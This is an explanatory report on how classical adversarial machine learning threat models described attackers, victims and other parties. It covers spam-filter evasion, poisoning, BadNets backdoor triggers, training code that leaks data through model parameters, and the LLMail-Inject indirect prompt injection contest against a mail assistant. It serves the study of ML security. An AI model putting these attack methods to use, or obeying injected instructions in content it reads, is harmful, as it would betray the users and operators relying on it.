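# Why classical adversarial machine learning threat models had no place for content authors or operators

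## What is a threat model, and who are the parties around a machine learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the field's first publication to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails until simple statistical filters let them through. Interest spread beyond spam after about 2014, when researchers showed that small, deliberate changes to a picture, often barely noticeable to a person, could make a neural network mistake one object for another. Later targets include malware detectors, speech recognition, face recognition and, in the 2020s, language models, which take in text and produce text in reply.

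Whether a system is secure depends on the assumed attacker. A spam filter that stops a stranger who can only send mail may fail against an employee who can relabel its training examples. Researchers write down their assumptions about the attacker as a threat model and sort the resulting attacks into taxonomies.

### Threat models and attack taxonomies

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Serban and colleagues leave out the "who" and define a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) include it in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), where the attacker's role is one of seven things to specify. The other six are the attacker's objective, capability, knowledge of the model, knowledge of the data, number of queries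 to the model, and whether they use feedback from earlier queries.

An earlier survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), also titled *SoK*, measures a system's security against the attacker goals and capabilities that its designers meant it to withstand. On this view, the claim that a filter is secure is incomplete unless it specifies those goals and capabilities. Serban and colleagues caution that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not much resemble any real one, and that whether the description is realistic, relevant and complete for a given system is a separate question. Threat modelling can also start from the data to be protected. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for the American standards institute NIST, treat it as a form of risk assessment that covers attack and defence for selected data within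 a system. For a company's mail, an analyst would then begin with the contents of the mailboxes and work outwards to everyone who could reach them.

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into classes along chosen dimensions. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, uses three: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, and capability of manipulating input data. Once an analyst has specified all three, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) uses the heading "threat model" only for the attacker's knowledge and access to the training set, and puts the attacker's goals under "attack type". Comparing papers therefore requires checking what each one includes under a heading.

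Of these terms, "capability" is used least consistently. In its broad sense it means what an attacker can read, change or query, whoever the attacker is. Papernot and colleagues use it roughly in this way, and include what the attacker knows about the model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) counts what an attacker has access to as knowledge, and only what an attacker can alter as capability. Duddu and colleagues give the word just two values, "honest-but-curious" and "malicious". An honest-but-curious attacker follows the procedure for its role and exploits whatever it happens to see, while a malicious one departs from the procedure. Only the broad sense makes the older and newer literature comparable.

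A role is the position that a party holds towards a system, such as user, operator or supplier. Roles are easy to confuse with capabilities because the two often go together, but parties in different roles can have the same capability. For example, a stranger who writes an e-mail can change its text before a filter examines it. So can a colleague who edits and forwards the message, or a software company whose code strips out the formatting on the way in. A taxonomy of capabilities puts all three in one class, although the defender can sign a contract with the software company, discipline the colleague, and do very little about the stranger.

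A trust model assigns a level of trust to each party around a system. Papernot and colleagues allow a party to be trusted, untrusted or partially trusted, meaning trusted to do some things but not others. They distinguish four broad classes of party: the owners of the data or environment in which the system runs, the providers who build it, the consumers who use its service, and outsiders who have some access to it or can only influence its inputs. Every party that is not fully trusted is a possible attacker, so the trust model and the threat model express the same assumptions.

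### Training and use

Most attacks happen in one of two periods in a model's life. A model is a function h(x; θ) that takes an input x and returns a prediction. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine which prediction it returns for a given input. In a basic spam filter, x might be a list of how often each word occurs in a message, and θ a weight for each word.

Training is the search for good values of θ. The classifier owner, meaning the party that trains and runs the classifier, collects n example messages x₁, …, xₙ with their correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and chooses a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. The learning algorithm then looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the examples:

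θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

When the model is in use, which the literature also calls inference or test time, θ stays fixed at θ̂ and the model computes h(x; θ̂) for new messages. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training examples or their labels, which changes θ̂. In evasion, the attacker changes x, but not θ̂, so that the trained model returns the wrong answer.

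The division is less clean in a system that keeps learning. If the company retrains its filter every night on the day's mail, each message the filter classifies during the day becomes a training example that night. Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker can slowly shift such a model through inputs submitted while it runs, and that observers have found such attacks on spam and network-intrusion detectors. A spammer can therefore influence training by sending mail, without access to the company's computers.

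With a language model, different organisations usually handle the two periods. One company trains the model at great expense, and many others build applications on it. A company that wants the finished model to behave as a mail assistant can write instructions in ordinary language instead of changing θ. The model receives these instructions as part of its input each time somebody uses it.

### One company's mail, with a filter and with an assistant

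Suppose a company's IT department trains a spam filter on old messages that employees have marked as spam or legitimate. The filter gives each new message one of these two labels. Messages labeled spam go to a junk folder, the rest go to the inbox, and the filter does nothing further with them.

Some years later the company subscribes to a mail assistant, which a software firm has built on an AI developer's language model. An employee asks it, for instance, to summarise the morning's mail and answer anyone asking about Thursday's meeting. The assistant reads the mailbox, writes the summary and sends the replies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant with access to a mailbox and a calendar. When its user asks it to send the day's schedule to the boss, the model produces two tool calls,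 one to read the calendar and one to write an e-mail. A tool call is structured text that the application's ordinary code recognises and carries out.

The same five roles help to describe the filter and the assistant, although not every role has a separate occupant in each.

| Role | Spam filter | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier owner | The company, whose IT department trains and runs the filter | No single counterpart: the AI developer trains the model and the software firm runs the application |
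| Operator: builds an application on a language model and deploys it | None, as there is no language model | The software firm |
| End user: the person for whom the application acts | The employee whose inbox the filter protects | The employee who asks for summaries and replies |
| Content author: an outside party whose text the application reads | Anyone who sends the employee a message | Anyone who sends the employee a message, an attachment or a calendar invitation |
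| Supplier: provides a model, dataset, training service or tool | Vendors of example messages and filtering code | The AI developer, and vendors of search or calendar tools |

The top two rows differ most. The company that owned the filter trained it, ran it and stood to lose if it failed. With the assistant, the AI developer does the training and the software firm runs the application, so the company's employees depend on both. If the IT department had built the assistant itself, the company would be the operator and its employees the end users.

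A person can also change roles from one message to the next. An employee is the end user of her own assistant, and when she writes to a colleague, she is a content author for his assistant. The term "supplier" is also broad. Duddu and colleagues divide the work of producing and running a model among eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client.

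AI developers have their own names for some of these parties. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its interface, and end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and assigns each instruction an authority level. OpenAI's "developer" is the operator in the mail example. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists up to three parties to a typical product: the application builder, the main user, and "third-party inputs" from web searches or other tools. The third is a kind of text, whose author in the mail example is the sender.

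### How the assistant's prompt is put together

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, the prompt, which the application assembles from several sources. Wallace and colleagues distinguish four types of message in it. The system message contains the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools, and only the application developer can provide it. User messages contain what the end user types. Model outputs are the model's own earlier replies and tool calls, and tool outputs are whatever the tools return, such as search results or the text of an e-mail. Special markers show where each message begins and what type it is.

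Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, published the prompts of a complete, if simulated, mail assistant. They built it for a public security contest in which 839 participants played the part of a hostile sender. The assistant's prompt came together in these steps:

1. The organisers, in the position of the operator, wrote a system prompt. It told the model that it was working inside an e-mail client and should answer queries from the user's received mail. It also described a tool for sending e-mail, with one field for the address and one for the body, and told the model to use the tool only when the user's query clearly called for it.
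2. The simulated user supplied a request. In the simplest level of the contest this was a request to summarise the two most recent messages, and in another it was a question about a project.
3. The application fetched the messages. For a summary it took the latest ones. For a question it searched the mailbox and returned the ten most relevant, so a sender who wanted the model to read a message first had to get it through the search.
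4. In the contest's second phase, the application put the query between one pair of markers and the e-mails between another. An addition to the system prompt explained the markers and told the model to follow instructions only from the query.

The model then continued the text, and could answer the user, call a tool, or do both. The organisers counted an attack as successful when a participant's e-mail escaped detection and led the model to call the sending tool with the right address and contents, although the user had not asked for this. Indirect prompt injection refers to instructions that a content author places in text for a model to read on someone else's behalf.

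The labels in a prompt do not always show who wrote the text. Wallace and colleagues advise developers of a summarising application to put the task in the system message and the third party's text in the user message, so that the model can tell instructions from data. A developer who follows this advice puts the third party's words under the user's label. Users do the same thing by accident. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who pastes text from an attacker's website into a request without knowing what it contains. The message type shows only where the text entered the prompt, so identifying who wrote it requires knowing how the operator built the application and where the user found the text.

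### The sender in both systems

Machine learning systems took input from outside authors before language models began to read mail. A spam filter and an assistant both handle messages from a sender. In the notation above, the sender of a spam message writes x, and the employee whom the filter serves does not. Taxonomies can differ in how they describe the sender. "An attacker who can modify inputs at the time of use" correctly describes a spammer. It also correctly describes someone who wears odd spectacles to fool a face-recognition lock, where the person in front of the camera is also the person asking to be let in. A taxonomy with only that description can place both attacks, but it does not separate the author of an input from the person whom the system serves.

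This report examines the claim that the threat models of classical adversarial machine learning, from 2004 to about 2019, had no place for content authors or operators. The claim needs qualifying because the spammers in the earliest papers were content authors, though not called that, and some work of the period named other parties around a model.

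## Whom did the taxonomies of 2004 to 2018 picture as the attacker and the victim?

The main taxonomies of this period describe two parties, a victim who trains and runs a classifier and an attacker who wants it to make mistakes. The papers also mention other people, such as mail recipients, rival merchants and users of biometric systems, but mostly in examples rather than in the taxonomies themselves.

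### The spammer and the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier learns from labelled examples and then labels new inputs as malicious or innocent. Adversary can alter any malicious input to try to get it labelled innocent. Adversary cannot alter innocent inputs, and the paper assumes that nobody has tampered with the training examples. In the basic game, a spammer can therefore get spam delivered but cannot get anyone else's mail blocked.

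Adversary earns a payoff u when a malicious input passes, and pays a cost W for altering it. Its expected utility is

Σ P(x, y) · [u(f(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where the sum runs over all inputs x and true labels y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination. The cost W reflects the fact that a spammer who removes the whole sales pitch from a message may get it delivered but will sell nothing.

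Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Their ordinary filter used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. In the scenario "Add Words", the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one point for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before words were added and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

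This game represents the person who reads the mail only through Classifier's payoffs, so the reader's losses count as losses for the filter's owner. Classifier lost one point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for blocking a legitimate message, because a lost message can be disastrous for the reader.

The introduction to *Adversarial Classification* describes more kinds of people than its game does. Merchants keep changing their websites to frustrate shopbots, programs that compare prices across shops. Webmasters manipulate pages and links to rise in search results. Both are content authors, since a program reads their pages on behalf of a shopper or a searcher. In file sharing, by contrast, users try to evade detection by media companies. Merchants, webmasters and file sharers all fit the position of Adversary, so the term does not distinguish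 between outsiders, suppliers of content and users.

### How a spammer gets past a linear filter

Dalvi and colleagues let Adversary know everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied an adversary who has to experiment. This adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit further messages to learn their labels. The adversary also has a cost function a(x), which is low for a message close to the ideal sales pitch and higher for a message further from it. The task is to find the cheapest message that the filter accepts:

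minimise a(x) subject to f(x) = legitimate

Lowd and Meek focused on linear classifiers, which include many spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that T is 2.0 and that the filter has these four weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| prize | +1.8 |
| transfer | +1.1 |
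| meeting | −0.6 |
| agenda | −0.5 |

A message with "prize" and "transfer" scores 1.8 + 1.1 = 2.9, so the filter blocks it. The spammer has to lower the score by at least 0.9 to get through. Adding "meeting" lowers it to 2.3, which is still too high. Adding "agenda" as well lowers it to 1.8, and the message passes with its offer unchanged.

Deleting "transfer" would also lower the score to 1.8, with a single change. Because the deletion might weaken the pitch, Lowd and Meek give each change its own cost. If adding a word costs 1 and deleting "transfer" costs 5, the spammer does better to add the two words, for a total cost of 2. Subtracting that from the payoff of 20 in the "Add Words" scenario leaves the spammer a net gain of 18.

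A spammer who does not know a filter's weights can send many versions of a message and see which ones arrive. To simulate this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients, and imagined an adversary who sends mail to a test account behind the filter. With a list of 1,000 common English words to try, the adversary needed a median of about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. Across all the word lists tested, the median disguised message needed at most 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum possible. These figures exclude runs in which the adversary never found a word that changed the label, which were 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy.

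The test account makes the spammer in this experiment a customer of the mail service as well as a content author. An account holder can see what the filter does with a message, which an outsider who sends mail to strangers normally cannot. Lowd and Meek's formal model includes only the adversary's ability to submit queries, which any other customer also has. The model leaves out the recipients who labelled the training messages, although they also had some influence over the filter.

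### Three axes and an intrusion detector

*Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning* deal with attacks on a finished filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, included attacks on training and proposed a taxonomy with three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other techniques, such as probing the learner.
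- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concentrates on one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack has a looser aim, such as getting any malicious input accepted.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets malicious inputs labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

Their running example is a network intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and labels each event as "normal" or "intrusion". Applied to this system, the axes give the following attacks:

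| Influence and specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Make the detector permit one specific intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Make the detector permit at least one intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the learner unusable |
| Exploratory | Find an intrusion that the detector permits, either from a small set (targeted) or of any kind (indiscriminate) | Find inputs that the learner misclassifies |

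The spam message with "meeting" and "agenda" is an exploratory integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer needs that particular message delivered, and indiscriminate if getting any one of several messages delivered would be enough.

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against a computer that the detector protects. By this definition, the immediate victim of every attack is the learner. The owners of the protected computers suffer when an intrusion follows or when the detector cuts off their legitimate traffic. The cell for targeted causative availability attacks is an exception, since it mentions a person who can no longer use the system.

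The 2006 paper also distinguishes systems that the end user trains from systems that learn from the data of many users or organisations. Barreno and colleagues present the choice mainly as a trade-off between the amount of training data and the secrecy of the classifier, rather than as a question of which contributors to trust. A detector with a global set of rules adapts faster to new intrusions, but anyone with access to a public copy can check whether an intrusion will pass before sending it.

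The discussion of defences also considers only two sides. In one proposed defence, the learner gives the adversary false information about which inputs it accepts. Barreno and colleagues observe that this swaps the two sides' roles, because the adversary is now in the position of a learner with corrupted training data.

### Whose costs the game counts

The same group later turned the axes into a game with explicit moves. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, worked it out for intrusion detection. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated it with spam. The article defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". The game runs as follows:

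1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for influencing the inputs that the finished classifier will face. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure for influencing the training data.
3. The algorithm H produces a classifier f from the training data.
4. The classifier labels the new inputs, and the players incur the total cost Σ C(x, f(x), y).

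Here C assigns a cost to each combination of an input x, the classifier's label f(x), and the true label y. Under the taxonomy, the high costs fall on malicious inputs that the classifier accepts in an integrity attack, and on innocent inputs that it rejects in an availability attack.

Each player could have a separate cost function, but to keep the explanation simple, the 2010 article generally assumes that any cost to the defender brings a similar benefit to the attacker. Barreno's thesis generally assumes a zero-sum game, in which the two players' costs always add up to the same amount. Both works count costs from the defender's point of view, so they don't count a third person's losses separately. If a company's filter wrongly blocks a customer's order, the customer's loss can count only as part of the company's.

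The attacker's influence over training is also expressed as a quantity. Barreno and colleagues report a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. Such an attacker can in general prevent the learner from keeping its error rate to at most ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). To prevent an error rate of 5 per cent or less, the attacker needs about 4.8 per cent of the examples. The bound does not depend on who the attacker is, so it is the same for a stranger who sends the examples by mail and a data vendor who sells them to the defender.

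Many of the worked examples nevertheless involve people other than the two players. In one, an "unscrupulous merchant" wants a network filter to treat traffic to a competitor's web store as an intrusion. Customers then cannot reach the store, and the competitor loses sales. In another, an attacker wants to stop people from receiving ordinary mail, and sends messages that combine spam with innocent words while the filter is collecting training data. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages. The senders of these legitimate messages, who are also content authors, are among the victims.

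Poisoning can also help a spammer's own messages get past a filter. Barreno and colleagues take the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and rearrange its words into a harmless remark about being careful what one buys. A filter that looks only at single words treats the two messages the same. If it is trained on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may later let the pitch through.

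In another example, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address in the "From" field. The victim then receives so many bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints that they can no longer find their real mail. The people who complain are content authors who have no wish to help the spammer, and the filter correctly treats their messages as non-spam. Barreno and colleagues class this as an exploratory availability attack. That category describes the effect on the inbox but does not distinguish the spammer, who caused the flood, from the strangers who wrote the replies. In the thesis's version, an attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, and the detector blocks that machine.

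The 2010 article also mentions parties who handle data on its way to the classifier, but it treats them as limits on what the attacker can do. Routers may add to or alter network packets in transit, and people who label training data by hand may prevent an attacker from choosing the labels. The definition of a threat model would have allowed the attacker to be a labeller or network carrier, but none of the examples includes one.

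### Users as victims

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to the taxonomy's list of security violations. Until then, the taxonomy had no category for an attacker who wanted information about other people. In a privacy violation, the adversary obtains information from the learner and compromises the secrecy or privacy of "the system's users". This definition included users as people whom the attack harms, but the game still had only an attacker and a defender.

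Huang and colleagues also describe the group's attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. In the "dictionary attack", the attacker sends messages that contain a very large number of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it gives every word in them a higher spam score, and legitimate mail containing those words becomes more likely to end up in the junk folder. The experiments used a training set of 10,000 messages and several word lists, including one of 90,000 words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. According to Barreno, an attacker who controls just 1 per cent of the training messages can make the filter unusable in this way.

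A "focused attack" targets one legitimate message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. The attacker guesses some of its words and puts them into spam, so that the filter will block the real message when it arrives. Barreno reports that this can stop the victim from receiving the message 90 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues suggest two motives for attacks of this kind. A spammer may want the filter to block a lot of legitimate mail, hoping that the user will switch it off and then see the spammer's advertisements. A business owner may want to keep a competitor from receiving orders by e-mail. In the second case, the attacker does not care whether anybody reads the attack messages, because their only purpose is to change how the filter treats messages that other people write later.

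The other case study concerns an internet service provider that looks for unusual volumes of traffic on its network. An attacker who plans to flood a target first adds extra traffic along the same route while the detector is training, so the detector learns that large swings on that route are normal. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the share of floods that the detector missed rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice. The attacker misleads the provider's detector, and the flood would also hurt whoever relies on the connection at the end of the route, but the analysis measures only the detector's errors.

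### Attacks as optimisation problems

*Wild Patterns*, a preprint of 2017 and a journal article of 2018, brings these ideas together in a more general formalism. It describes the attacker's knowledge as a tuple:

K = (D, X, f, w)

In this tuple, D is the training data, X is the set of features the classifier measures, f is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w is the trained parameters. For the linear filter above, X is the list of words the filter checks for and w contains their weights.

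An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four components of the tuple. One with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has to collect similar data and train a substitute classifier on it. Even the attacker in a "zero-knowledge" attack, who can only query the system, knows what task it performs, "as any other potential user" would. This wording implies that an attacker may also be a user, but the tuple does not record whether the attacker is one.

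The attacker's capability consists of influence over the data and limits on what may be changed. Malicious code, for instance, has to keep working after the attacker has disguised it. If D_c is the attacker's original set of samples, Φ(D_c) is the space of permitted modifications. The best attack is then

D_c* ∈ arg max over D_c′ ∈ Φ(D_c) of A(D_c′, K)

where A measures how well the modified samples D_c′ serve the attacker's goal. In the numerical example, D_c contains the message with "prize" and "transfer". Suppose that Φ(D_c) allows the attacker to add up to two words from the filter's list, and that A is higher when the score is lower. The attacker knows the weights and can calculate that "meeting" and "agenda" are the best additions.

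The same formula covers poisoning and changes to images. For images, the constraint is usually a maximum distance between the original and the altered version. *Wild Patterns* reports an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, in which small changes to the pixels made the system mistake a laundry detergent for a cup. The constraint limits how much the pixels may change but does not identify who could change them.

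The definitions of the attacker's goal place users among the potential victims. An availability violation compromises functions that the system offers to legitimate users. A privacy violation may reveal information about the system, its users or its data, and the survey mentions attacks that recover the face and fingerprint templates of people enrolled in biometric systems. A targeted attack may be aimed at a particular user.

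The survey also describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a trained neural network and releases it publicly. Other developers use the network in their products, and the attacker can later trigger chosen errors with special inputs. The attacker is a supplier, and the victim is a developer who trusted the supplier's model. *Wild Patterns* nevertheless classifies these attacks as poisoning, along with attacks in which an outsider slips bad examples into someone else's training data. A developer would need to vet the model's source to prevent the first kind and inspect incoming examples to prevent the second.

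### The parties in each scheme

Unlike the 2018 trust model of Papernot and colleagues, none of these works begins with a list of the parties around a system, so the table below collects the parties from the works' definitions and examples. The last column lists people or organisations that appear in a work's examples or experiments, or that its assumptions imply, but that have no separate position in its formal scheme.

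| Work | Attacker | Defender | Who is harmed | Parties without a position of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | A spammer or other author of malicious inputs | The owner of the classifier | The owner, whose payoffs include the reader's losses | The reader, innocent senders, sources of training data |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | A spammer who can query the filter | The owner of the filter | The owner, when spam passes | Recipients who label the training mail, other account holders |
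| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Anyone who can send events to the learner or influence its training | The learner and its administrators | The learner, and in one class a person or service | Organisations whose data train a shared detector |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | A spammer, virus author or dishonest merchant | The party that chooses the learning algorithm | The defender, and in the examples mail recipients and competitors | Labellers, network carriers, strangers who reply to spam |
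| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | A party that corrupts data or extracts information | The party that chooses the learning algorithm | The defender, and users whose privacy or mail suffers | Senders of blocked mail, customers of the internet provider |
| *Wild Patterns*, 2017 | Anyone who can manipulate data, including the publisher of a corrupted model | The designer of the system | The system and its legitimate users | Suppliers of models, developers who build on them |

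The table shows that content authors had some place in the taxonomies. The spammer was the standard attacker from the start, and the dictionary attack even let spammers affect how a filter treated other people's messages. However, the taxonomies did not distinguish a content author from anyone else who could change the same data. Most of the harm they described resulted from wrong labels, but there were exceptions, including leaks of private information and the flood of replies to a forged "From" address.

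These systems had no operators in the strict sense. The nearest counterpart is a company that runs a classifier for other people, such as a mail provider, and all six works treat that company as a defender. If a mail provider deliberately labelled a rival's newsletters as spam to keep its customers from seeing them, the filter would be working as the provider intended. If the provider also supplied the "true" labels, the filter's decisions would not count as errors in the game of 2010.

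## Which work before 2020 did name other parties?

Most of the work before 2020 that named other parties dealt with a single attack or a single type of system. Two general works also named them. A 2018 survey listed four classes of party, and a 2019 catalogue had separate entries for malicious suppliers.

### Four classes of party in a survey of 2018

Papernot and colleagues use the example of an IT organisation that checks who is logging in by face recognition to illustrate the four classes of party in their trust model. The organisation is the data owner, the software vendor is the system provider, and the people who log in are the consumers. Outsiders include other users and adversaries within the enterprise. Under this model, the sender of an e-mail would also count as an outsider.

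A 2016 preprint of the same survey has no trust model. Its threat model consists of the attack surface and the adversary's capabilities and goals. The 2018 version inserts the trust model after the attack surface and adds particular parties to several passages that otherwise changed little:

| Subject of the passage | 2016 preprint | Addition in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge of the model | The adversary has some information about the model or its training data | Untrusted actors in the data pipeline may be the source |
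| Inserting training examples | The adversary adds examples to the training set | The adversary may do this as a malicious user |
| Altering training examples | The adversary changes the data directly | An untrusted data collection component may provide the opportunity |
| Tampering with the learning algorithm | The adversary changes the algorithm | Colluding with an untrusted training component can make this easy |
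| Confidentiality and privacy | Models can be valuable, and training data can be private | Users may want to protect their data from the model's owner, or from other users |

The last addition is the most relevant to operators, because it means a model's owner can be a threat to its users. Papernot and colleagues call this a common setting in medical applications. Their concern covers only the secrecy of users' data, not an owner who makes the model give users harmful answers.

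Another revision narrowed the range of victims. Both versions describe an attacker who makes a self-driving car stop. In the 2016 version this causes a standstill on the highway, which harms other drivers, but in the 2018 version it prevents the owner from using the car. According to the 2018 version, a secure vision model is not enough to keep the road open to other vehicles, but that problem is outside the survey's scope.

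Papernot and colleagues examine the possible trust models without recommending one. They do so "through the prism of the adversarial capability space", so capabilities still determine the classes of attack. For training, they rank four capabilities from weaker to stronger: reading the data, inserting examples, modifying examples, and corrupting the learning algorithm. They sort attacks on finished models by the attacker's knowledge and access. An analyst can use the four classes of party to decide whom to worry about, but must work out separately which attacks each party could carry out.

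In his October 2018 keynote talk, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) summarised how researchers usually presented the field. They contrasted attacks at training time with attacks at test time, and grouped the attackers' goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability. He does not mention the four classes of party in his summary of this "classic threat model".

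### A supplier who trains the model

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied an attacker who trains a neural network for someone else. They noted that earlier poisoning research typically assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data or sent inputs to a classifier that kept learning. They considered these assumptions reasonable for models that needed little enough computation to be trained in-house. But deep networks could take weeks to train on many processors, so companies often paid a cloud service to train them or adapted a network that someone else had published.

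Their threat model has two parties, a "user" who wants a network and a "trainer" who supplies it. When the user outsources the training, the attack works as follows:

1. The user sends the trainer a description of the network F, such as the number and size of its layers.
2. The trainer returns a set of parameters, Θ′.
3. The user measures the network's accuracy on a validation set that the trainer has not seen, and accepts the network if accuracy(F with Θ′) ≥ a*, where a* is the user's target.
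4. Once in use, the network gives normal answers until an input contains a "trigger", a feature that the trainer has chosen in secret. It then gives a wrong answer.

The trainer can change any part of the training procedure and may even set the parameters by hand. In their experiments, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set.

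The first experiments used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. In 90 versions of the attack, each meant to make the network read one digit as another, the error rate on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. A user who tested the network on ordinary images would have had no reason to reject it. In another version, the network was meant to read every digit with a trigger as the next digit up, and it did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

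The next experiment used American traffic signs and three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb, and a picture of a flower. With any of these triggers, the backdoored networks labelled more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

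Finally, they considered a user who downloads the American network and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retraining used only clean images, but it did not remove the backdoor:

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
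| From the backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

For the last row, the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger were multiplied by 20. This produced the 25-point drop reported in the paper's abstract, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, so a careful user would have had a better chance of noticing a problem.

Gu and colleagues inspected the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection that then hosted 39 models, to see how easily an attacker could distribute such a network. Anyone could edit the collection's wiki page to add a model or change a download link. A listing could include a checksum, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does, but they found 22 listings without one. For another model, the checksum did not match the file, but nobody had mentioned this in the 24 comments on its page.

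The "user" in *BadNets* is the company or developer that obtains the network, so the threat model has no role for the people in the car. It also has no separate role for whoever puts the note on the stop sign, who could be the trainer, an accomplice, or a stranger who happened to use a yellow note. In each case, that person has authored something the car reads but is neither the car's maker nor its driver.

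### A supplier who writes the training code

Companies that trained their own models could also be at risk from suppliers. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a "client" who trains a model on private data with someone else's code. The code might come from a software library, or from an online marketplace that runs it in an isolated environment. The code's provider has access only to the finished model, not to the data or the training. The marketplace's operator is a third party, whom Song and colleagues assume to be honest.

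Suppose the company with the spam filter bought its training code and trained the filter on employees' mail. The code's author could not read the mail during training, but the code could hide parts of the mail in the filter. The author could recover those parts once the company released the filter or let customers use it.

If the provider can obtain the whole model, the simplest method is to store the training data in the parameters. Each parameter is a 32-bit number, and its last bits have little effect on the model's predictions. The malicious code compresses and encrypts some of the data, then writes the result into those bits. One of the models sorted newsgroup posts by topic and had 2.6 million parameters. Using 22 bits of each made about 57 million bits available, which held 70 per cent of a training set of roughly 10,000 documents. The model's accuracy was 80.60 per cent, compared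 with 80.58 per cent for a version trained without the malicious code.

The provider can also hide the data through the training objective. Many learning algorithms minimise the average loss plus a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated models. A malicious provider can add a penalty that is lowest when the parameters resemble the secret data. A client who reads the code could mistake this for an ordinary technique for improving the model.

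Song and colleagues also found a method for a provider who can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels:

1. The code generates artificial inputs and adds them to the training set.
2. It uses the labels of these inputs to store the secret, so that in a model with two labels, each input stores one bit.
3. The model memorises the artificial examples while also learning its real task.
4. After the client has put the model into service, the provider generates the same inputs again, submits them, and reads the secret from the answers.

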